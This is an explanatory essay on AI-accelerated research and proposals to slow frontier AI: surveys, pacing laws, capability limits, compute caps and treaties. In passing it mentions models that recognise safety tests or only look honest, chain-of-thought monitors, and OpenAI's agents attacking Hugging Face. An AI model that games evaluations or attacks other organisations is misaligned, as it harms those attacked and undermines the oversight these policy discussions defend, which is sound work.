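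Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, those using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, with good reason. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

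But AI can greatly increase each researcher's productivity while speeding up the company's overall progress much less. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more training compute and researchers find better methods. If each normally provides half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).

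Researchers also need compute for experiments, so tripling their speed isn't enough to triple the rate at which they improve methods. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas. That is close to what Anthropic's staff say, but it isn't strong confirmation, because slightly different assumptions would give a quite different number.

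Cotra points out that if AI keeps speeding up the research that improves it, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident because its view changed several times during the assessment. Progress could also slow as the remaining ideas get harder to find. The extrapolation is worth taking seriously as a warning, but one year of partly hidden data from one company is weak evidence for a forecast.

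### Whether safety work keeps up

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and KSL quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". An early warning is useful only if someone notices it in time, so METR's finding is a fairly good argument for letting outsiders look at the data.

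There is some evidence that people check AI's work less as they use it more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Another person had formally reviewed about 80 percent of the code changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. But weighting the results by contributor removes the gap between AI-written and other changes. Part of the gap may therefore come from a few very active people, some of whom skipped reviews before they had agents.

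AI can speed up safety research too. If it doubled progress on both alignment and capabilities, developers might keep the same amount of protection at each new level of capability. METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks, so it doesn't show that alignment research will speed up as much as capabilities research. A researcher can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but often can't tell whether a model is honest or has learned to look honest. AI will probably help most with the parts of safety research that people can easily score, such as finding known kinds of bad behaviour.

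### Stronger models or wider use

People would lose less from a slowdown of frontier research if they could get most of AI's benefits by using existing models more widely. Mammography is an example. The Swedish radiologists used an older version of their program. On Norwegian scans, a newer version gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1 percent for the older version. But both versions gave the highest score to only about 45 percent of the cancers that appeared between screenings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests that such programs may be near the limit of their accuracy, and that the remaining problem is how best to combine them with radiologists.

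The table gives a rough judgment for other benefits.

| Benefit | What limits it most now | Cost of a year without stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer | Hospitals that don't yet use AI | Almost none |
| New drugs | Trials in people, and knowledge of disease | Little for drugs already in trials, more for later ones |
| Software | Review, older systems and demand | Probably modest |
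| Proofs of open problems | The ability of the models | Large |

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argues that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He acknowledges that cells and animals grow at their own speed and that trials take time. But he thinks trials are often slow because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. A drug that worked extremely well could pass a smaller and shorter trial. His 2024 forecast counts from the arrival of powerful AI, while his newer forecast of cures within 5 to 10 years counts from September 2026.

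In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. They think adoption happens only as fast as human institutions can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to reorganise their buildings and their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

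Ordinary businesses offer a lot of evidence for their view. Rajan complains in Mint that AI may solve famous mathematical problems while his bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a money transfer. Even at the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI increased output by 44 percent in newer codebases but only about 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain may be due to chance. Most companies have plenty of old code, and many have staff with much less practice using AI.

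AI research is the best counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Anthropic can use a new model internally as soon as it has trained it, without waiting for a regulator or for customers to change their habits. If METR is right, AI has already sped up its own development while most of the economy has barely changed. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect slow benefits than slow progress in the models. This is a problem for optimists, because the models could become much more dangerous before most people have gained much from them.

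How much AI can speed up cures depends heavily on testing. If researchers normally need five years to find a drug and seven to test it, AI that made the first stage ten times faster would cut the total from 12 years to 7.5. Even an AI that found the drug instantly would leave seven years of testing. On the 7.5-year schedule, a project that began in late 2026 would deliver its drug in 2034. That is within Amodei's forecast, but it requires the first candidate to work, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

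Rentosertib fits this pattern. Insilico took about 18 months to go from a target to a candidate molecule, but more than four years later it had published only a small trial with an uncertain effect. Amodei could still be right if AI makes drugs far more likely to work, or if researchers can test many of them at the same time. But this would have to hold for most major diseases. His forecast looks too optimistic unless governments also make trials much faster, which they could start doing now, with or without stronger models.

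## What experts and the public say about speed

Governments can use surveys to learn how much risk experts expect from AI and how fast voters want it to develop, which trials and accident reports don't measure. The answers depend a lot on who replies and how the pollster words the question.

### Researchers who publish on AI

AI Impacts, the group that collects cases of resisted technologies, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited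 by mistake. For the previous edition, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people replied, or 15 percent.

Both editions asked some respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future".

| Preferred speed | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | 25% |
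| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38% | 34% |

In 2023, the last group consisted of 23 percent who preferred somewhat faster progress and 16 percent who preferred much faster. The 2024 figures add up to only 97 percent, and Portfolio doesn't account for the rest.

Researchers were split almost evenly in late 2024. The share who wanted much slower progress had nearly doubled since 2023, when 675 people answered. If about as many answered in 2024, the increase is unlikely to be chance. But the 2023 question included the assumption that "any change in speed affects all projects equally", which removes the worry that a rival will take the lead. A researcher could therefore answer "slower" and still oppose a slowdown in one country.

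The low response rate is a bigger problem. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. If researchers who want slower progress were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 34 percent of respondents who want it would correspond to about 20 percent of the people invited.

In its defence, AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group kept the topic out of the invitation, paid people to take part and sent reminders. In 2023, the group also found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to reply, but those who did were about as worried as the rest. That is reassuring about senior researchers, but not about people who ignored the survey because the subject bores them. Researchers at frontier companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies now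 publish less.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a more recent survey that the publication Cybernews ran online in October 2026. Nearly 40 percent of its 103 researchers wanted frontier development to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what appears to be the same survey and reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted after the accidents of 2026, but this survey is weak evidence that it did. Even if the sample were random, its margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

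### The median of 10 percent

AI Impacts also asked researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The median may exaggerate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small change can move it straight from 5 to 10. When AI Impacts pooled the 2024 answers to three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, so the median would have been lower if slightly fewer had done so.

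A change of wording had the same effect in 2023, when AI Impacts randomly gave respondents one of three versions. The median answer was 5 percent for the general version and for one limited to the next 100 years, but 10 percent for the version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Yet losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The third version's wording probably reminded people of a particular danger.

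Who answers can matter much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer to a similar question was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure from 2023. The Harvard question added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, and AI had improved since 2023, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

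The researchers also disagree widely among themselves. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of those in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1 percent or less, while another quarter put it at 25 percent or more. He concludes that outsiders can't defer to experts who don't agree. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that these numbers come from no validated method, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on guesses nobody can justify.

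Critics are right that 10 percent is not a measurement. AI researchers have no earlier superintelligences to base an estimate on, the way engineers can use past collapses to estimate the risk to a bridge. But the same objection applies to an estimate of 0.1 percent. The survey is good evidence that informed people haven't ruled out a disaster, which is enough to justify studying the danger but not enough to decide how fast AI research should go.

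Low estimates of AI risk are also hard to interpret. A reader of Hanania's essay notes that some optimists may expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. If a researcher puts the risk at 2 percent because she expects strict regulation, it would be a mistake to cite her estimate as a reason not to regulate.

Researchers who agree on the risk can still reasonably disagree about speed, because the best delay in the timing models Bostrom describes depends heavily on whether the models include only people alive today or also future generations.

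Many researchers also worry more about other harms. In the 2024 survey, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the median of 10 percent, since people can take a danger seriously without naming it as their main concern.

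### When experts expect powerful AI

Beliefs about timing affect how urgent slowing AI research seems. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 may think safety research has time to catch up without a slowdown, while someone who expects it in 2028 may not.

Estimates of timing are even more sensitive to wording than estimates of risk. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain by any real difference between the two events.

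*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing, selection and anchoring (being swayed by the first number one sees) as common faults of expert surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament that Clancy used, tries to reduce these faults by questioning the same panel repeatedly to see who changes their mind.

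In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

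The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. When the survey began in April, the best model could do this for tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, models would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, rather than in 2030 as the experts predicted. Perhaps the experts expected progress to slow down, or perhaps they didn't compare their two answers.

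The institute also misworded one of its own findings. It asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23 percent. It first reported this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress, but someone certain that progress will be slow might still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the report after a critic objected.

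The public seems keener than experts to slow AI, although we would expect the opposite if short timelines were the main reason for wanting to slow it. One likely reason is that the public expects less good from AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Portfolio cites, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of American adults.

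### What Americans want

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (October 2026) reported that 64 percent of adults in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC thought AI was developing "too fast", including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Earlier polls also found majorities in favour of caution, including those reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) and Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

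| Who ran or paid for the poll | Date and sample | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP and NORC | Published October 2026, US adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Fox News | December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, 20% |
| Axios and Harris | 2025, US public | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly despite errors | 77%, 23% |
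| AI Policy Institute | 2023, 1,001 Americans | Slow down or speed up | 72%, 8% |

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating AI, got a result close to those of the news organisations, so a slanted question is a poor explanation for the majority.

The AP-NORC and Fox News polls show how much the answer choices matter. AP-NORC let people say that the speed was about right, and 27 percent did. Fox News offered no such choice. Its cautious option drew about 16 points more than AP-NORC's "too fast", and its rapid option drew about 12 points more than AP-NORC's "too slow". Those differences add up to 28 points, close to the 27 percent who told AP-NORC the speed was about right. The polls were ten months apart and covered slightly different populations, so the match may be partly luck. But a good share of Fox's 80 percent were probably content with the current speed.

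"Careful" is also easier to agree with than "slow", because someone can want companies to test their models thoroughly without wanting any delay to the next one. The AP-NORC question is the better measure of how many people think AI is moving too quickly, though it doesn't measure whether they would accept later cures or higher prices in return for a slowdown.

The polls that found 72 percent in 2023 and 64 percent in 2026 asked different questions, so the drop doesn't mean that Americans have become more relaxed. In Fox News's own polls, the share who were extremely or very worried about AI rose 7 points over two years, to 63 percent.

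In a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, most respondents wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop. CBS News ran the survey from 16 to 18 September 2026 and reported it in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A ban limited to superintelligence may be more popular than a complete halt. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* describes a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,118 Americans, in which 63 percent said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Few people had thought much about the subject then, but someone can consistently want to keep ChatGPT and forbid superintelligence.

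### China and other countries

Most people in the CBS News survey also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. They didn't have to choose between this and their wish to slow down, but it would be difficult to do both unless China slows down too.

Public views on competing with China also depend on how the question is asked. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In its second 2023 poll, the AI Policy Institute presented five versions of the argument that it is better for America to build powerful AI than for China to do so, and most respondents rejected each one. Americans seem to want to stay ahead of China but to rank safety higher when they have to compare the two. To test that properly, a pollster would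 need to ask everyone in a sample whether they support a pause, adding "even if China does not" for a randomly chosen half.

People outside the United States also worry about AI. In mid-September 2026, Politico surveyed 12,407 adults in six Western countries. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that 51 percent of respondents in Britain, 50 percent in Canada, 48 percent in France and the United States, and 45 percent in Germany worried about uncontrolled AI development, and that the share was lowest in Spain.

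In the same poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and 17 percent considered it almost certain, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Few of them have studied the question, so their answers are very weak evidence about the actual risk. But the answers do suggest that many voters would be ready to listen to a politician who supported a slowdown.

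People in China, which Politico didn't survey, appear to be much more positive about AI. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos questions people online, which in China leaves out many poorer and rural people. Its question was also about products, not speed, and someone who likes today's AI may still want companies to take longer over the next model.

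## Options between full speed and a halt

Most Americans in these surveys want AI to slow down but not to stop. A government acting on that preference would still have to decide what to restrict, what should trigger and end the restriction, and who should check that companies comply. The choice of what to restrict matters a lot because a ban on selling a dangerous model, for example, would not stop its developer from using it internally to build the next one.

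### Self-policing

The least restrictive option is to let companies set their own speed and safety rules. This is roughly what the United States has under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mint, *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standard on powerful AI models*), but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory can keep training whatever it likes unless its internal controls or auditor lead it to stop, and it can start again whenever it chooses. The advantage of this option is that the public gets every benefit of AI as soon as companies can deliver it.

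Amodei doesn't think self-policing is enough, but he gives a good account of how it can work. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done this, the companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

This probably works for practices that demand little of a company and attract recruits, but not for a delay that could lose it its lead. Amodei also admits that Anthropic has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also doubts that anyone could write a rule for risk reports that an unwilling company couldn't game. Supporters of self-policing can reply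 that regulators make mistakes too, and that people rarely blame them for the cures they delay. Those problems are a reason to design regulation carefully, but they don't show that a company can judge its own product well.

### Steering

Steering, the policy of putting protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it into advice for governments and funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They describe three kinds of protective technology:

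- Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less dangerous, as better alignment would do for AI.
- Defensive technologies protect people from it without changing it, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
- Substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does compared with coal.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a similar policy in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants faster progress on technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He also wants them to work without a powerful central authority, which would rule out something like Bostrom's system of worldwide surveillance.

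Steering preserves nearly all the benefits of technology, because funders mostly spend their money differently. A government might also hold back a dangerous technology, but only until protection against it is ready.

Protective technologies are hard to tell from dangerous ones. An AI model that finds security flaws helps a hospital repair its computers and a criminal break into them. Amodei expects the AI systems that carry these risks to be among the best tools for defending against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse. If he is right, a developer can describe almost any advance as defensive.

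One way to test such a claim is to imagine that everyone gets the technology on the same day. An air filter would protect its owner even if terrorists had one too. The model that finds security flaws would help whoever acted first, so its developer could make it more protective by giving hospitals and banks access a few months early. This fits Sandbrink and colleagues' advice, which is mainly about timing. But a head start for defenders does little good if the danger comes from the model itself, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

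Mowshowitz therefore has a good objection to Barak when he says that steering AI would also require a cap on the speed of progress. Buterin seems to accept a similar point. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggests that if making people legally liable for harm from AI isn't enough, governments should be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time.

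### Pacing

Amodei wants to combine outside inspection with limits on how fast models improve. In September 2026, he proposed that each frontier company give independent evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could enter the company's offices, read its internal risk assessments and publish what they find, within some limits for confidentiality and security, according to NDTV Profit.

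He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Competition law may prevent this, because rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Governments might therefore have to grant an exemption. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should start setting standards voluntarily while they wait for laws.

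Finally, he wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. These could begin with a ban on uses such as designing biological weapons, then add safety assessments before release, limits on AI's ability to improve itself and perhaps broader limits on speed. He thinks the first two are more achievable than a global slowdown. He would also tighten controls on chip exports to preserve the American lead, which makes it harder to get China's cooperation. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to uphold American dominance of AI.

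Amodei would have companies use the extra time to fix weaknesses in how they monitor and isolate their models, improve alignment, study what happens inside models, and develop tests that a capable model can't easily evade.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Lifland reprints much of the detail. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. To limit recursive self-improvement, companies would have to observe a *waiting period*, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The last principle is pacing, which for Amodei means blocking models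 that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period keeps most of the benefits, because the developer could still sell the new model or use it for safety research. It also slows development by a larger proportion as AI gets faster at research. Suppose each model helps build the next one, and the work takes 120 days. A 90-day waiting period lengthens the cycle to 210 days. If AI later cuts the work to 10 days, the waiting period lengthens the cycle from 10 days to 100. However fast the models become, the cycle can repeat at most about four times a year.

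A company could try to avoid the waiting period by splitting one large improvement into ten small ones, none of which is significant on its own. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its waiting period. They would find it harder to check what the company does with a new model during the waiting period, because making a model more reliable can count as safety research and also make it more capable.

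Mowshowitz mainly worries that outsiders won't be able to enforce much. He says companies haven't given evaluators the full access an employee has, because they want to protect their trade secrets. He also points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, and keeps a separate one for its own decisions. The law Amodei proposes would partly address this by making access compulsory. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stronger rules, and companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

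Someone also has to decide when a risk is too high. Lifland expects bitter disputes over this, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

### Shared limits on capability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a level of capability that none of them will exceed until they can monitor their models better. He proposed this in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 and suggested how to measure that level.

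His measure is perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln p.

Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0 on completely predictable text. Assuming he uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of exp(−0.99), or 37 percent. The model that began to solve open mathematical problems scored about 0.76, which corresponds to 47 percent. Pachocki expects more surprising abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 percent.

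He uses a general measure mainly because he doesn't know what those abilities will be. A hacking test can detect only hacking skill, while lower perplexity has come with abilities nobody had thought to test for. He also expects more capable models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make the tests less reliable just as the models become more dangerous.

Developers could pass the limit once they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Until then, developers could keep selling existing models and building new ones below the limit.

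Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should begin, according to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026). He also didn't say exactly what the milestone is or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). These are large gaps, since a company can easily support a limit it doesn't expect to reach soon.

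Perplexity also misses a lot of progress. It measures the model after pretraining, but developers then train it further and teach it to reason through problems step by step. This can greatly improve the model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier and was far less capable. A limit based only on perplexity would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and wants to use other measurements as well, but he doesn't specify them.

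Comparing companies is difficult too, because they test their models on different text and divide it into tokens differently. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's own code. Microsoft has published a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models, but it could do so only because it has access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokens. Other companies would need a shared test set, which someone would have to keep secret so that nobody trained on it.

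OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, soon went further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's five principles, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they think even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were smart enough. Altman would raise the limits as safety measures improve and as people become more capable. Under this proposal, a developer who proved that its model was aligned might still have to wait.

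### Caps on research compute

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research and development. Suppose a company uses half of its chips to serve customers and half for research. A government could cap research at a tenth of the chips and let the company use the rest to serve more customers. People would keep today's AI, possibly at a lower price, while new models arrived more slowly.

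Lifland prefers such caps to rules that block a model until its developer shows it is safe. His group argues in a separate post that pacing based on safety evidence is the wrong approach for now. Since experts can't yet assess the risks reliably, such rules require officials to make a disputed judgment about every important model. An inspector enforcing a cap only has to check how many chips a company is using and what for. The cap also applies before a dangerous ability appears, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that ability in time.

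Amodei has also suggested limits on compute, but he thinks companies could evade them more easily than tests of how a model behaves. For instance, a company might describe research as customer service. Someone would also have to decide whether the limits cover safety research. Including it would slow work meant to make AI safe, but exempting it would give companies a reason to label other research as safety research.

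Another objection to a compute cap is that models also improve through better methods. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, prefers perplexity to compute as a measure. But researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap slows improvements in methods too. In the simple model that Cotra used, where labour and experiments matter equally, AI that multiplies research labour by nine makes methods improve three times as fast. Cutting the compute for experiments to a ninth would cancel that gain, because the product of labour and compute would stay the same. The cap would have to become stricter each time AI made researchers more productive.

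Lifland wants to start with a pause, which would be a cap of zero, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations then failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Otherwise, he would keep dangerous AI from being built until people knew with high confidence how to build it safely.

### Ten years without new training chips

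In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a pause of about ten years that would restrict chip production rather than rely on companies' promises. Two of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian, explained the proposal to Nautilus. Chip makers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but be practically useless for building new ones, because they would lack some of the operations that training requires.

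People could keep using today's AI throughout the pause, and the new chips might make it cheaper. Governments could also have the chips run only models that have passed safety tests. This kind of pause would leave a smaller overhang than one in which companies kept buying training chips, because factories would need time to start making those chips again.

Enforcement would begin with the chip makers. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company makes the mirrors for those machines, so a few governments could control the supply. They would also have to find existing training chips and check that nobody was training with them. Fithian thinks they could find most of these chips through sales and tax records, although the tools for checking what the chips are doing still need work.

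Cheating would also be difficult because training takes so much compute. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If a more advanced model needed ten times as much compute, someone with 1,000 hidden chips would have to train it for about 400 years. Better methods discovered during the pause would shorten that time. If the compute required to reach a given level fell by half every year, the same 1,000 chips could do the job in about five months by the tenth year. The compute required might fall more slowly during a pause, since researchers couldn't run large experiments, but a ten-year plan can't assume it will stay the same.

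Better software and longer reasoning could also make existing models more capable without new training. Models already in use would still pose a state risk, which is another reason to run only approved models on the new chips.

The plan assumes both the United States and China want to pause, as long as each can verify that the other is doing so. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while and that this might interest China in joining, but he doesn't expect such a pause to last ten years. He says the hardest part may be getting governments to agree.

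### An international halt

The most restrictive proposal is the treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in November 2025. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later.

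The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations developers could use to train a model. Nobody could use more than 10^24, and anyone who used between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, four times the upper limit. People could keep using models like this, but nobody could train another on that scale.

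Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, 16 would need about two years to reach the upper limit but only a week to reach the lower one. Under this rule, it would therefore be hard to train a forbidden model in secret, but much easier to train a smaller one without the required approval.

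Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. They include this ban because a pause that only restricted chips would still let people use better methods to build more capable models with the same compute. The coalition would look for violations through interviews and whistleblowers, and it could sanction countries that refused to join or, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

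The ban on research is probably the hardest part to defend. Inspectors can count chips, but a new training method may be a few lines of mathematics that also have innocent uses. A government could also use the ban as an excuse to watch scientists it dislikes. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, gives up benefits from better AI and ends the American lead. They reply that racing to superintelligence is more dangerous, including for political freedom. This argument is strong if the risk of extinction is near 10 percent, and much weaker if it is one in a million.

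They believed their treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but warned that further progress could make it less effective. As models become more capable at research, a limit on new training does less to protect people from the models that already exist.

### Who has to prove what

The most important difference between these options is what happens when nobody knows whether the next model is safe. Some, like More's proactionary principle, let research continue unless someone shows that it is dangerous, while others, like the Wingspread Declaration, stop it until someone shows that it is safe.

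Suppose a new model passes every safety test, but its developers suspect that it recognised the tests. Under the White House accord, the company can carry on because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. With the same evidence, a company that has reached a shared limit like Pachocki's must wait until someone shows that it can monitor what comes next.

A proposal that sounds moderate can therefore be very strict. If developers needed 30 years to create a good enough monitor, Pachocki's limit would hold them back three times as long as the ten-year pause. If they needed six months, the limit would delay them by at most six months, while the ten-year pause might continue for most of a decade after the problem was solved.

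Under Amodei's plan, the government could block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, which suggests that officials must show the danger. But he has also proposed checkpoints at which developers must provide evidence of safety, and a checkpoint that nobody can pass amounts to a pause. Whether his law would ever stop research therefore depends on who must provide evidence and how much. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

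Waiting periods and compute caps postpone this dispute because they apply to safe and dangerous models alike. They delay some harmless work, but nobody has to prove anything before they take effect. Someone still has to decide when to relax them.

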